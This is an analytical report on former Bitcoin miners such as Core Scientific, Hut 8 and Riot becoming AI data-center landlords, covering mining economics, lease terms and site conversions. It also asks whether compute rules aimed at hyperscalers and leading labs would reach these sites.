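# Bitcoin mining companies that become AI data-center hosts, and whether AI compute rules would reach them

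## What a Bitcoin mine has that AI companies want

Bitcoin mining companies earn money by running many specialised computers to process transactions on the Bitcoin network. Since 2024, most large publicly traded mining companies have begun converting their sites for artificial intelligence (AI). Some lease land or buildings to AI companies, and others buy AI chips and rent out access to them. The term "former miner" covers any company that earned most of its revenue from mining cryptocurrency and now hosts or rents out AI computing, whether or not it still mines. According to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026), by late November 2026 most large miners were relying on AI leases for growth, and American Bitcoin and BitFuFu were among the few companies still focused mainly on Bitcoin.

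People who work on AI policy follow this change because some ideas for governing the most capable AI systems depend on only a handful of companies controlling enough computing power to build them. That assumption gets weaker if former miners become large AI operators themselves, but not if they only rent their facilities to the same handful of companies.

### Inside a mine

Bitcoin miners combine a guessed number with a batch of recent transactions (a block) and run the combination through a mathematical function called a hash. The network pays the first miner whose result falls below a set target. No known method beats guessing, so miners make as many guesses per second as their machines and electricity allow. About every two weeks, the network adjusts the target so that someone wins roughly every ten minutes, however much equipment is running.

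The machines that do the guessing contain mining ASICs, chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function. One recent model, Bitmain's Antminer S21 XP, makes 270 trillion guesses a second and draws 3,645 watts. A mine with 100 megawatts of power could run about 27,000 of them, ignoring the power used by fans and pumps.

These chips are useless for AI. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers held in fast memory, and a mining ASIC has neither the general arithmetic units nor the memory for that. Ethereum miners, unlike Bitcoin miners, used graphics chips until mining on that network ended in 2022. A company that converts a Bitcoin mine has to sell, move or scrap the machines, but it keeps the land, the permits and the grid connection.

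The buildings are usually worth little to an AI tenant. A mine that loses power for an hour loses only an hour's income, so miners spend almost nothing on backup systems. In *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry, Pilz and Heim (2023) put the supporting infrastructure of an ordinary data center at $5 million to $15 million per megawatt. Industry experts told them of crypto mines that cost as little as $500,000 per megawatt. The mines' power supply is worth more to the tenant than the buildings. By Pilz and Heim's figures, cryptocurrency mining of all kinds drew about 15 gigawatts in 2021, a third of what the world's data centers consumed.

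### Why miners want to leave

Miners receive most of their income as newly created bitcoins, and the Bitcoin software halves that payment every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. Schwab Asset Management's *Bitcoin Mining Economics and the Pivot to AI* dates the halvings to 2012, 2016, 2020 and 2024. The 2024 halving cut the payment from 6.25 bitcoins per block to 3.125, without a matching cut in miners' electricity bills.

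The industry tracks the result with a number called hashprice, the revenue that a miner can expect per day from one petahash per second (PH/s), meaning a thousand trillion guesses a second. In simplified form:

hashprice = 144 × (3.125 + fees per block) × price of one bitcoin ÷ computing power of the whole network in PH/s

The 144 is the number of ten-minute blocks in a day. An individual miner controls none of these terms. A lower bitcoin price cuts every miner's revenue. A competitor's new warehouse also cuts a miner's revenue, because it spreads the same coins over a larger network.

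Hashprice settled at $35.06 on November 22, 2025, according to Harper and Farahani's *Hashprice At All Time Lows*. By February 5, 2026 it was under $32, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Hits Record Low as BTC Falls Below $70,000* (2026). It recovered somewhat over the summer. Then the price of Bitcoin dropped again, to $56,085 on November 20, less than half of its October 2025 peak above $126,000 (Slashdot, *Bitcoin Drops to $56,085, a Two-Year Low, in Worst Month Since 2022*, 2026). Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026) reports a record low hashprice of $25.93 on November 29 and a reading of $19.04 on December 6. The November figure is a daily settlement and the December figure is a snapshot, so they are not strictly comparable, but both are well below any hashprice before November 2026.

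At $19.04, Belov calculates, an S21 XP earns about $5.14 a day and uses $4.37 of electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. An older Antminer S19K Pro earns $2.28 and uses $3.31 of electricity, so its owner would do better to switch it off. Belov expected the next reset of the network's target to make mining 6.59% easier, which would not be enough to make the older machine profitable.

Electricity is also only part of the cost. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners' real prize is power as AI reshapes mining* reports an estimate by the asset manager CoinShares that the miners it tracks spent a weighted average of about $79,995 in cash per bitcoin produced in the first quarter of 2026. That average changes as miners shut down their worst machines, but it was far above November's price.

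Reuters' *Bitcoin falls to its lowest in two years* (2026) linked bitcoin's November slide to worries over stretched valuations in artificial intelligence, the same business the miners are moving into.

The miners' move into AI is easy to overstate. Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) reported in April that the companies were on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year. CoinShares put the share at "as much as 70%", up from roughly 30%, according to CryptoSlate. But forecasts for individual companies vary widely. Analysts' estimates that Ansari (2026) compiled for the data firm Visible Alpha in February put AI at about 70% of 2026 revenue at IREN, Core Scientific and TeraWulf, but 34% at Cipher, 15% at HIVE and 13% at Riot. CoinShares also counted more than $70 billion of AI contracts at listed miners by early 2026, but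 these are promises of future payment, mostly for capacity that the companies had yet to build.

### What a megawatt earns

A miner with a fixed supply of power has to decide what to run on it, and can compare the options by revenue per megawatt-hour. A mining fleet that uses *e* joules per trillion guesses draws *e* kilowatts for each PH/s, so its revenue per megawatt-hour is hashprice divided by 0.024 × *e*.

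Figures for AI hosting are harder to trust, since many come from companies with something to sell. Fidelity, which sells a Bitcoin fund and has no data centers to let, is a more trustworthy source than most. According to CryptoSlate, its analysts estimated in January 2026 that mining and AI pay equally well at a hashprice of about $60 to $70 for a fleet that uses 20 joules per trillion guesses. By the formula above, that is $125 to $146 per megawatt-hour. On December 6 the same fleet would have earned about $40 from mining.

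TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026), from early September, has the most detailed figures by type of business. Its publisher, BlocksBridge Consulting, is a communications firm that serves the mining industry, so the figures need an independent check. The table compares them with revenue calculated from Belov's machine figures. The last column assumes the megawatt runs all year at the same rate.

| Use of the power | Date | Revenue per MWh | Revenue per MW per year | Source |
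|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, Antminer S19K Pro | December 6, 2026 | $34 | $0.3 million | Belov |
| Mining, Antminer S21 XP | December 6, 2026 | $59 | $0.5 million | Belov |
| Mining, Antminer S23 Hyd. (newest) | early September 2026 | $179 | $1.6 million | TheEnergyMag |
| Renting out powered space, median | second quarter of 2026 | $175 | $1.5 million | TheEnergyMag |
| Renting out AI chips, median | second quarter of 2026 | $941 | $8.2 million | TheEnergyMag |

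In September, a miner with the newest machines took in as much per megawatt-hour as a typical landlord to AI companies. The miner then fell behind because hashprice dropped. At Bitmain's rating of 9.5 joules per trillion guesses, the S23 Hyd. would have earned about $84 per megawatt-hour in December, less than half the landlord's revenue.

Even at equal revenue, the landlord is better off. AI leases run for years at agreed rates, and under many of them the tenant pays for electricity. The miner pays for power out of its $59 or $84. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner of an S21 XP keeps about $9 per megawatt-hour to cover the machine, staff and repairs.

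The landlord figure is reasonably consistent with Fidelity's estimate, but it is rough. It is the median for six companies whose results ranged from $86 to $300, and TheEnergyMag had to guess how much of each site was switched on during the quarter.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses a market rental price of $2.40 an hour for one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and a peak load of about 131 megawatts for a site with 100,000 of them. At those figures, renting out every chip every hour would bring in roughly $1,830 per megawatt-hour. The four companies in TheEnergyMag's sample took in about half that, which is plausible for businesses with some idle chips and discounts for long contracts.

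Unlike landlords, these companies also have to buy the chips. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that a megawatt's worth of H100 systems cost about $32 million. At $8.2 million a year in revenue per megawatt, recovering that cost takes nearly four years, before any spending on power, buildings or interest, and newer chips come out in the meantime. Bitdeer, a mining company that also rents out AI chips, had the highest revenue per megawatt-hour in the sample, $1,213, but its AI cloud business still cost more to run than it brought in.

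Schwab Asset Management is less sure that miners should leave mining. Its analysts simulated a site that buys power at $40 per megawatt-hour and runs the most efficient chips for each job. Answering users' requests with trained AI models (inference) earned the most after costs, mining came second, and training new models lost money. Because demand for inference peaks in business hours, they argue, mining remains the best use of power at night. That argument is fair for a company that owns its AI chips and rents them out by the hour, but much weaker for a landlord, whose tenant owes rent at night too. The analysis also dates from the spring, before hashprice fell below $20.

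### Why AI companies want the sites

People in the industry told Pilz and Heim that large cloud companies were already struggling in 2023 to find sites above 100 megawatts, and the first reason they gave was power. The wait for a grid connection has since become the main constraint. Newkirk and colleagues assume a new connection takes two and a half to five years, depending on the state, and cite waits of more than five years in some regions. Their state figures come from the queues for new power plants, which they use as a stand-in for large consumers, so the true wait at a given site could be shorter or longer. Building a private gas plant does not reliably avoid the delay, because manufacturers quote four to seven years for new turbines.

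Their paper also estimates the cost of delay. Each hour that a site is not running costs its owner the rent that the chips could have earned elsewhere. For the 100,000-chip site, that comes to $240,000 an hour, or $2.1 billion a year. A year of electricity for the same site, at six cents per kilowatt-hour and constant peak load, would cost about $69 million, or about one-thirtieth as much. The estimate overstates the value of speed because it counts revenue rather than profit and assumes that the chips would otherwise sit idle, when a sensible buyer would order them later. But even at a tenth of the estimate, a year's delay would cost more than a year's electricity.

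A miner's site already has a grid connection, so only construction remains. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that a well-run large project takes under a year to build, while TheEnergyMag writes that an AI campus can take years to finance and build. In either case, the developer doesn't have to wait in the grid connection queue for the power the miner already has. Many miners also advertise much larger amounts of power that they have only applied for, and they have to wait for that power like other applicants.

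AI companies can also avoid the queue by building an off-grid site with solar panels and batteries. Newkirk and colleagues expect such a site to take two years, and they find that it beats a new grid connection in most of the United States once the cost of delay is counted. But the power in their West Texas example costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the grid price they use for Houston is 5.5 cents. An existing mine offers a rare combination of early power and a price near the grid price.

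A new site also needs permission, and its neighbours have reasons to object. Newkirk and colleagues cite a report by the Virginia legislature which found that building data centers could add $37 a month to a typical household's electricity costs. New power lines also meet resistance. TheEnergyMag noted in September 2026 that Texas regulators had approved two large ones in the west of the state amid an outcry from landowners. A mine has already been through any dispute over its land use, and its power lines and substation are already built. But a conversion still needs building permits, and residents who put up with a few warehouses may not welcome a data-center campus.

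### Three ways to earn from AI

A former miner can sell three things. The simplest is a lease of land and power, in which the miner provides a site with a grid connection and the tenant builds the data center. In colocation, the miner provides a finished building with power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own computers. The miner can also become a GPU cloud, which owns AI chips and rents out access to them. Specialised GPU cloud firms are often called neoclouds.

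Control passes from the former miner to the customer at a different point in each. In the diagram, the former miner controls what is to the left of the double bar, and the customer controls what is to the right.

```
Land and power lease:  site || building > chips > cluster > models
Colocation:            site > building || chips > cluster > models
GPU cloud:             site > building > chips || cluster > models
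```

A cluster here means the chips and the network and software that make them work as one machine. The bar in the third line can also fall one step further right, because some GPU clouds give customers bare machines to run themselves, while others operate the cluster and sell access to it.

The three also combine. A former miner may rent a building to a GPU cloud, which fills it with chips and rents those to an AI company to train a model. TheEnergyMag estimates that CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU clouds, pays about $322 per megawatt-hour for its data centers, while former miners acting as landlords mostly receive $140 to $200. CoreWeave's figure includes costs beyond rent, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they give an idea of how much business can lie between the owner of the land and the user of the chips.

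### Do conversions add new operators?

Training a leading AI model takes a large data center, because it requires thousands of AI chips with very fast connections between them. Pilz and Heim argued in 2023 that this makes data centers a useful place to monitor and regulate AI development. At the time, the tech giants built most of the large ones, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the cloud market. With so few companies in control, a government might settle for a narrow regime, meaning rules on AI compute or training that bind only the hyperscalers and the leading labs. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies, and leading labs are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. Such rules would be cheap to enforce and would leave everyone else alone.

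A narrow regime, which covers only a named group of companies, fails if someone outside the group can assemble a frontier-scale cluster or rent one to a customer who is also outside it. Former miners look like candidates because they have the electric power that the large companies are short of. But their total megawatts don't show how much computing the regime would miss, because some of their sites may serve companies it already covers. If a former miner leases a 300-megawatt site to Google, the site adds to Google's computing power, and a rule that binds Google covers it. If the former miner instead fills the site with its own chips and rents them to any paying customer, the site becomes a new source of large-scale computing, run by a company that a narrow regime would not name.

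Four questions separate these situations:

1. Who owns the power and the buildings?
2. Who owns the AI chips?
3. Who runs the cluster?
4. Whose models are trained or served there?

The type of contract usually answers the first two questions. The other two are harder to answer, because a GPU cloud can own every chip on a site and still have a hyperscaler as its only customer, and because companies announce who their tenants are more readily than what the tenants do with the machines.

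## Core Scientific rents its former mining halls to CoreWeave

Core Scientific began mining in 2017 and plans to switch off its last mining machines by December 31, 2026. *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* (Chowdhary, 2026) puts colocation at about 92% of the company's revenue in the third quarter. Almost all of that colocation revenue comes from one tenant, the GPU cloud CoreWeave.

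### From bankruptcy to one large tenant

In its first years, Core Scientific mined bitcoin for itself and housed mining machines for other owners. It listed on Nasdaq in January 2022 at a valuation above $4 billion. At the end of that year, it filed for bankruptcy, with heavy debts and the price of bitcoin collapsing. It kept its sites running and came out of bankruptcy in January 2024.

A month later, Core Scientific signed its first contract with CoreWeave, for 16 megawatts in Austin, Texas. It signed a second, for 200 megawatts, in June 2024, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025. CoreWeave then exercised a series of options to reach about 590 megawatts by early 2025. These figures are for IT capacity, the power available to the computers. A site draws more than that from the grid.

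The terms appear in Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2026), an April notice to investors. Except in Austin, each contract runs for 12 years, and CoreWeave can extend it twice by five years. CoreWeave pays $100 a month per kilowatt, rising by 3.5% a year, plus the cost of electricity. The rent comes to $1.2 million per megawatt in the first year, or about $137 per megawatt-hour if the computers always run at full power. Former miners acting as landlords typically charge slightly more, at $140 to $200 per megawatt-hour.

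The rent is low partly because CoreWeave is paying for the construction. At sites other than Austin, CoreWeave covers the building costs, then takes half off its monthly rent until it has recovered up to $1.5 million per megawatt, which takes about two and a half years. The credits can total $859 million. The whole program should cost about $5.5 billion, so CoreWeave pays most of the cost of converting Core Scientific's property.

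### The takeover that failed

In July 2025 CoreWeave, itself a former miner, offered to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion in CoreWeave shares. CoreWeave wanted sites that already had grid connections because new connections take a long time to get. Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, told Fortune (2025) that only the miners could offer power on the scale CoreWeave wanted, which is an overstatement because AI companies also build on new sites. The purchase would also have spared CoreWeave most of the rent it owed Core Scientific, which expects about $10 billion from the contracts over their lives.

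Core Scientific's shareholders voted the offer down on October 30, 2025. According to The Next Web's *Core Scientific pivots to AMD with 2.5GW AI data-centre pact*, they doubted that the price reflected the value of the land and power. The offer was also to be paid in shares, so accepting it would have exposed them to CoreWeave's later losses. *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (Wang, 2025) reports that CoreWeave's stock had lost 56% in six months by mid-December.

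If the merger had gone through, one company would have owned the buildings and the chips at all the CoreWeave sites, and it could have kept Core Scientific's undeveloped land for its own use. Instead, Core Scientific stayed independent and found a second tenant.

### Results in the third quarter of 2026

Core Scientific's colocation revenue reached $215.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $15 million a year earlier, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). The company was billing for 485 megawatts on September 30.

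"Billing" means that Core Scientific has handed over the space and rent is due, whether or not AI chips are running there. According to the 10-K, tenants in large colocation deals usually owe rent on their full capacity, however little they use.

The revenue figure also includes electricity that Core Scientific buys and resells at cost. Core Scientific (2026) reported $136.7 million of colocation revenue for the second quarter, including $35.1 million for electricity and $98.8 million in fees for the space itself.

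Capital spending in the third quarter was $985.1 million, more than four times the company's total revenue of $232.9 million. Core Scientific has borrowed heavily to pay for this. In April 2026 it set out to raise $3.3 billion through a subsidiary that holds the CoreWeave sites. In the 8-K, it forecasts that the subsidiary will take in $7.8 billion between 2026 and 2031, again including resold electricity. Only $379 million of that would remain after running costs, interest, debt repayments and other outgoings, so the subsidiary would have little to spare if a tenant stopped paying.

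Mining is now a small, unprofitable part of Core Scientific's business. According to Chowdhary, the company's mining for itself brought in $12.3 million in the third quarter, down from $57.4 million a year earlier, and lost $7.5 million before overheads. The number of machines in use fell by almost half between January and the end of September. On November 5, chief executive Adam Sullivan told analysts, "We expect to complete our exit from Bitcoin mining by year end."

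Core Scientific mined at a loss for months before stopping. According to its 10-K, it did so because it had already committed to buying power at sites it was converting and had obligations to a few customers whose mining machines it housed. Mining earned back part of the cost of power it had to buy anyway.

### The second agreement: AMD and an unnamed cloud provider

On July 28, 2026, Core Scientific announced an agreement with AMD, which designs AI chips and competes with Nvidia. The agreement covers 529 megawatts on five campuses under 15-year leases. AMD also has an option on up to 1,925 megawatts more through December 2028. That option, which AMD may never use, makes up almost four-fifths of the 2.5 gigawatts that news reports often give as the size of the deal.

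ServerNews' *AMD станет крупным клиентом Core Scientific* (2026) lists the capacity of each site: 185 megawatts in Pecos, Texas; 110 in Hunt County, Texas; 120 in Dalton, Georgia; 82 in Muskogee, Oklahoma; and 32 in Auburn, Alabama. The first halls should open in the first half of 2027 and the last by the end of 2028, so none of this capacity was operating in autumn 2026.

Quartz (2026) reports that AMD directly leases only part of the capacity, the 377 megawatts at Pecos, Hunt County and Muskogee, and that a cloud provider the companies have not named leases the 152 megawatts at Auburn and Dalton. The Next Web writes of several such providers, but Core Scientific (2026) referred to one on its July earnings call.

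AMD has a triple-net lease, under which the tenant pays the property's taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of rent. The cloud provider has a modified gross lease, which leaves some of the running costs with the landlord. AMD has also backstopped the cloud provider's lease for the full 15 years, promising to pay the rent if the provider does not.

In return, AMD received the right to buy up to 30 million Core Scientific shares at $23.47 each. The right takes effect for 12,222 shares with each megawatt leased, so AMD gets space for its chips and also gains if Core Scientific's value rises.

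The new leases appear to pay more per kilowatt than CoreWeave's. Core Scientific expects more than $14 billion from them over 15 years, with rent rising 2.5% a year. For 529 megawatts, that implies a starting rent of about $123 per kilowatt per month, nearly a quarter more than CoreWeave's $100. The comparison is rough because Core Scientific may be paying for more of the construction this time.

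### What has to change inside a mine

Core Scientific's largest campus for CoreWeave is in Denton, north of Dallas, and has eight buildings on about 64 acres. The site was a working Bitcoin mine, so its conversion shows how much of a mine an AI tenant can use.

Once the mining machines are out, the company has to supply power to much denser equipment. Ordinary office computing uses 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack (a cabinet of computers), according to the 10-K, while AI racks need 50 kilowatts or more, and increasingly over 100. A mine is closer to AI power levels than an ordinary data center is, because mining machines usually stand on open shelves, and 14 Antminer S21 XPs on one shelf would draw 51 kilowatts. The substation and heavy cables may therefore be adequate already, but the wiring near the computers is not, because an AI rack usually has two separate power supplies to keep it running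 if one fails.

Cooling needs a bigger change. In most mines, fans blow outside air over the chips and push it out through the wall. Heat and dust shorten the machines' lives, but a broken machine costs the miner only what that machine would have earned. An AI rack gives off too much heat in too small a space for fans to remove. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kilowatts in a single cabinet. Pumps send liquid through metal plates on the chips, and the liquid carries the heat to equipment outdoors. For the same rise in temperature, a litre of water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air. A mine built for water-cooled mining machines may have pipes worth keeping, but an air-cooled mine needs the whole system installed.

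The cooling equipment, batteries and transformers also use power, so Core Scientific designed its CoreWeave sites to draw about 1.5 megawatts from the grid, on average, for each megawatt that reaches the computers. The table gives each site's capacity from the April 2026 8-K.

| Site | What was there before | Grid power (MW) | IT capacity (MW) | Share left for computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | Mine | 394 | 262 | 66% |
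| Marble, North Carolina | Mine | 117 | 65 | 56% |
| Dalton 1, Georgia | Mine | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Dalton 4, Georgia | Undeveloped land | 220 | 145 | 66% |
| Muskogee, Oklahoma | No mine mentioned | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Austin, Texas | Building leased from another owner | 20 | 16.5 | 83% |

A mine has few uses for power besides mining, so nearly all of its grid power reaches the machines. Treating a miner's grid power as its future AI capacity therefore overstates that capacity, at Denton by half. The table also shows that only about 61% of the capacity CoreWeave rents is at former mines. The rest came from new construction and from the Austin building, which Core Scientific itself rents.

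The halls also need backup power, because a mine has almost none. When a cluster stops during a training run, thousands of expensive chips sit idle, and the developer loses any progress made since the last saved copy of the model. Every CoreWeave site therefore has batteries that take over at once and generators that start soon after. CoreWeave can claim back part of its rent after certain power failures or changes in temperature and humidity, and it may be able to end the contract if they keep happening.

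An AI site also needs far more capacity than a mine to move data, both to the outside world and between its own chips. A mining machine receives a little data about each new block and occasionally sends back an answer, so an ordinary internet connection can serve a large mine. An AI developer has to move huge training datasets and copies of models, which takes fibre-optic lines. Core Scientific says in its 10-K that it usually gave its mines enough fibre from the start. Even if it did, an AI site would still need high-capacity links between its chips.

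Chips in a training cluster need a fast network because they constantly exchange results, whereas mining machines each work alone. One slow connection can hold up the rest of the cluster. Copper cables can carry data at the speeds required for only a few metres, so the longer links use optical fibre and banks of switches. This equipment takes up a lot of room. The Marble building has two halls for computers and two for networking, and Muskogee has two for computers and one for networking.

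The last problem is the building itself. A GB200 NVL72 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, and many racks stand close together, with pipes and cables between the rows. A shed with light shelving may not have a suitable floor or enough height. At Denton, the contractors had to pour so much new concrete that bad weather in the summer of 2025 delayed them by about 60 days, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Wang summarises. The delay suggests that the work went beyond the existing halls.

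### Cost, time and demolition

Building all six CoreWeave facilities should cost about $5.5 billion, or $9.3 million per megawatt of IT capacity. That is within the range Pilz and Heim gave for ordinary data centers, so building at a former mine is not unusually cheap.

Core Scientific doesn't give a separate construction figure for Denton. At the average rate, Denton's 262 megawatts would cost about $2.4 billion. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) cites an earlier company plan to spend $6.1 billion on the site. That is more than the current budget for all six facilities, so the $6.1 billion probably includes more than construction.

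*CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives a higher estimate. It puts Denton's capital cost at $9.9 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. Buildings alone could not cost that much, so the figure must include the computers. If both estimates are about right, CoreWeave's equipment at Denton cost roughly three times as much as the halls.

The work took about two years. Contractors started in the third quarter of 2024, and Core Scientific had 132 megawatts ready for CoreWeave by March 2026. Epoch AI concludes from satellite images and company statements that the full 262 megawatts was running by early July.

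Core Scientific's billing supports an early finish at Denton. In mid-July it was billing for 437 megawatts. All the CoreWeave sites except Dalton 4 have a combined full capacity of about 444 megawatts, so nearly all of Denton must have been ready. By the same arithmetic, most of the roughly 100 megawatts still missing at the end of September was probably at Dalton 4, which had no mine to convert.

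Completion was delayed by several months, and CoreWeave had to agree on later start dates with its own customer. Besides weather, Wang mentions an alleged transformer fire at Denton as a possible cause.

For sites still unfinished in April 2026, CoreWeave's contracts set a penalty of $20,000 a day from the 31st day of delay and $30,000 a day from the 61st. At full capacity, Muskogee alone should earn Core Scientific about $230,000 a day in rent, so lost rent is a much stronger reason to finish on time than the penalties are.

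New buildings don't necessarily take longer than conversions. Work on the 70-megawatt Muskogee building began in the first quarter of 2025, and in April 2026 the company expected to finish it by the end of June. Parameter reports a plan to convert the Pecos mine to 200 megawatts of colocation in about 12 months. That schedule looks optimistic, because Denton took twice as long for somewhat more capacity.

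Besides the land and the grid connection, Core Scientific can usually keep the substation and the main power cables, and sometimes a building. Epoch AI found a Texas state filing for work on Building A at Denton, an existing structure of about 27,700 square feet. The plan is to turn its interior into a data hall for $110 million, between September 2026 and the end of May 2027.

Epoch AI expects this to add 20 megawatts, so the interior work alone would cost $5.5 million per megawatt. The 20-megawatt figure is less certain than the cost of the work, because Core Scientific's 8-K counts all eight buildings towards the 262 megawatts that Epoch AI considers already complete.

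Elsewhere, Core Scientific has demolished buildings or equipment. It had to correct its accounts for the first three quarters of 2025, partly because it kept counting the value of assets it had decided to demolish during conversions. The demolitions seem inconsistent with the 10-K, in which the company describes its mines as typically built to high data-center standards.

Core Scientific hasn't published a comparison of demolition and reuse, but its rent allows a rough one. Pilz and Heim heard of mines costing as little as $500,000 per megawatt, which equals five months of CoreWeave's starting rent of $100,000 per megawatt per month. If working around such a building would delay opening by more than about five months, the landlord would do better to tear it down, even if everything inside could be reused. A sturdier building would justify a longer delay because it would cost more to replace.

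### Who controls the computing

The answers to the four questions differ between the two agreements.

| | CoreWeave sites, about 590 MW | AMD's own leases, 377 MW | Unnamed cloud provider's leases, 152 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage, autumn 2026 | 485 MW billing on September 30 | Not yet open | Not yet open |
| Power and buildings | Core Scientific, with exceptions | Core Scientific | Core Scientific |
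| AI chips | CoreWeave | AMD or its customers | Probably the cloud provider |
| Running the cluster | CoreWeave, perhaps with its customers | Undisclosed | Probably the cloud provider |
| Models | OpenAI's at Denton, by press accounts; otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

At Denton, the city owns the land, leases it to Core Scientific for about $54,000 a month, and supplies the power through its municipal utility. If the power contract ends, so does the land lease, and the city keeps whatever Core Scientific has built there. CoreWeave also owns some of the equipment it paid for until its own contract ends. But Core Scientific is the utility customer at all the CoreWeave sites, so it is the company that controls the power supply.

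CoreWeave's ownership of the chips is clearer. Epoch AI lists it as the chip owner at Denton and estimates that the site has the computing power of 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This estimate is based on the power available, and chips can be installed later than the power. For the end of December 2025, Epoch AI estimates the equivalent of 65,000 H100s. A little over 16,000 chips were online by then, according to The Energy Mag, citing a report by *The Information* based on CoreWeave's internal messages. If they were Nvidia B200s, as Epoch AI estimates, their combined peak speed would have matched that of roughly 36,000 H100s.

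The same report says that CoreWeave installed the chips for OpenAI. Wang and the *Wall Street Journal* also name OpenAI as the intended user, and Epoch AI lists it as the "likely" one. Core Scientific mentions only CoreWeave in its 8-K. The evidence that OpenAI is the user is good, but it comes from journalists and leaked messages. It doesn't establish whether OpenAI trains new models at Denton or serves existing ones there. Denton accounts for about 45% of the capacity that CoreWeave rents from Core Scientific. The users of the other sites are not public.

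Core Scientific may not know much more than the public does about what CoreWeave runs on the machines. According to its 10-K, colocation customers keep control of their hardware, software and data. Core Scientific spent only $4.8 million on colocation staff in the second quarter of 2026, which is consistent with looking after the buildings and leaving the computers to its tenant. CoreWeave may be able to end a contract after repeated unauthorised entry to its space.

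Still, a landlord like Core Scientific can learn some things from outside the machines. Core Scientific passes the electricity bill on to CoreWeave, so it knows how much power each site uses, which limits how much computing can be done there. It could also notice large deliveries of equipment. Sudden changes in power use might suggest a training run, but they would not identify the model or its developer. AMD's triple-net leases could leave the landlord with even less information, since the tenant usually handles power and maintenance under such leases.

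So far, Core Scientific's conversions have given an existing GPU cloud more space, and nearly half of that space apparently serves a leading lab. A narrow regime that binds OpenAI would cover any models the company trains at Denton, whoever owns the building.

The AMD agreement is harder to classify. AMD is neither a hyperscaler nor a leading lab, and its announcement refers only to "end customers". It has agreed to supply chips to Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither company has been publicly linked to these sites. If either moves in, the result will look much like Denton. The unnamed cloud provider is more likely to bring in a new operator. AMD's backstop lets a landlord accept a tenant whose credit might not be good enough for a 15-year lease, and the 152 megawatts at Auburn and Dalton would give that tenant more than half as much IT capacity as Denton has.

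## Hut 8 and Riot lease sites to leading AI labs

Core Scientific rents to a GPU cloud, which then finds the users. Hut 8 and Riot Platforms, two other former miners, deal more directly with the labs. At Hut 8's new campus in Louisiana, one GPU cloud is the intermediary between Hut 8 and Anthropic. At Riot's campus in Corsicana, Texas, Anthropic is the tenant and will own the machines. Of the Hut 8 and Riot sites leased in this section, only a 25-megawatt hall that Riot rents to AMD was earning rent by the autumn of 2026.

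### River Bend, party by party

In December 2025, Hut 8 (2025) announced a partnership to build data centers for Anthropic, starting at its River Bend campus in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana. Hut 8 develops and owns the campus. Fluidstack, a GPU cloud, rents it and will run the clusters. Google has agreed to pay the rent if Fluidstack doesn't, and Anthropic will use the computing power.

The lease covers 245 megawatts of IT capacity for 15 years. Hut 8 (2025) valued it at $7.0 billion, or up to $17.7 billion if the tenant takes every renewal. The rent averages about $159 per kilowatt per month over the first 15 years. Core Scientific's leases with AMD and its unnamed cloud provider average about $147 on the same basis.

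The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, is to supply 330 megawatts, so about 74% of the grid power will reach the computers. At Denton, the share is 66%. A site designed for AI from the start may waste less power than a converted mine, although two sites are too few to be sure.

River Bend, Hut 8's Louisiana site, is a new development rather than a converted mine. In the December announcement, Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, described the company's business as developing "greenfield data center sites", meaning sites on undeveloped land. The announcement lists River Bend as under construction, separately from Hut 8's mining sites in Alberta, New York and Texas. Hut 8 therefore had no existing grid connection to reuse and had to obtain a new power supply, which it had experience of doing from its years in mining.

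News reports often mention a much larger figure, 2,295 megawatts, which has three parts:

- 245 megawatts that Fluidstack has leased.
- Up to 1,000 megawatts more at River Bend. The tenant has a right of first offer, so Hut 8 must offer it the space before looking for anyone else. The tenant doesn't have to accept, and the site would first need more power.
- Up to 1,050 megawatts at other Hut 8 sites, which Hut 8 and Anthropic "may" investigate and develop together.

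Only about a tenth of the total is under contract. The second part also looks too large for the site. *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by the state agency Louisiana Economic Development, puts River Bend's potential at up to 1,000 megawatts of grid power. At the first phase's ratio of grid power to IT capacity, that would support about 740 megawatts of computers. Hut 8's figures imply 1,245 megawatts of computers, which would need nearly 1,700 megawatts from the grid.

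The same agency said that construction had already begun when it made its announcement and that it expected operations to start by the second quarter of 2027. James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, spoke of early 2027. On either schedule, River Bend would not yet be open in early December 2026.

### Who owns the chips at River Bend?

Hut 8 describes the clusters as "operated by Fluidstack" but doesn't say who owns them. The state agency calls Fluidstack the tenant and doesn't name an owner for the chips either.

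Fluidstack may own the chips and rent them to Anthropic, as CoreWeave apparently does for OpenAI at Denton. Anthropic may instead own them and pay Fluidstack to run them. Google could also own them, since it designs AI chips, supplies them to Anthropic and has invested in Anthropic. Or a finance company could buy the chips and lease them to any of the three.

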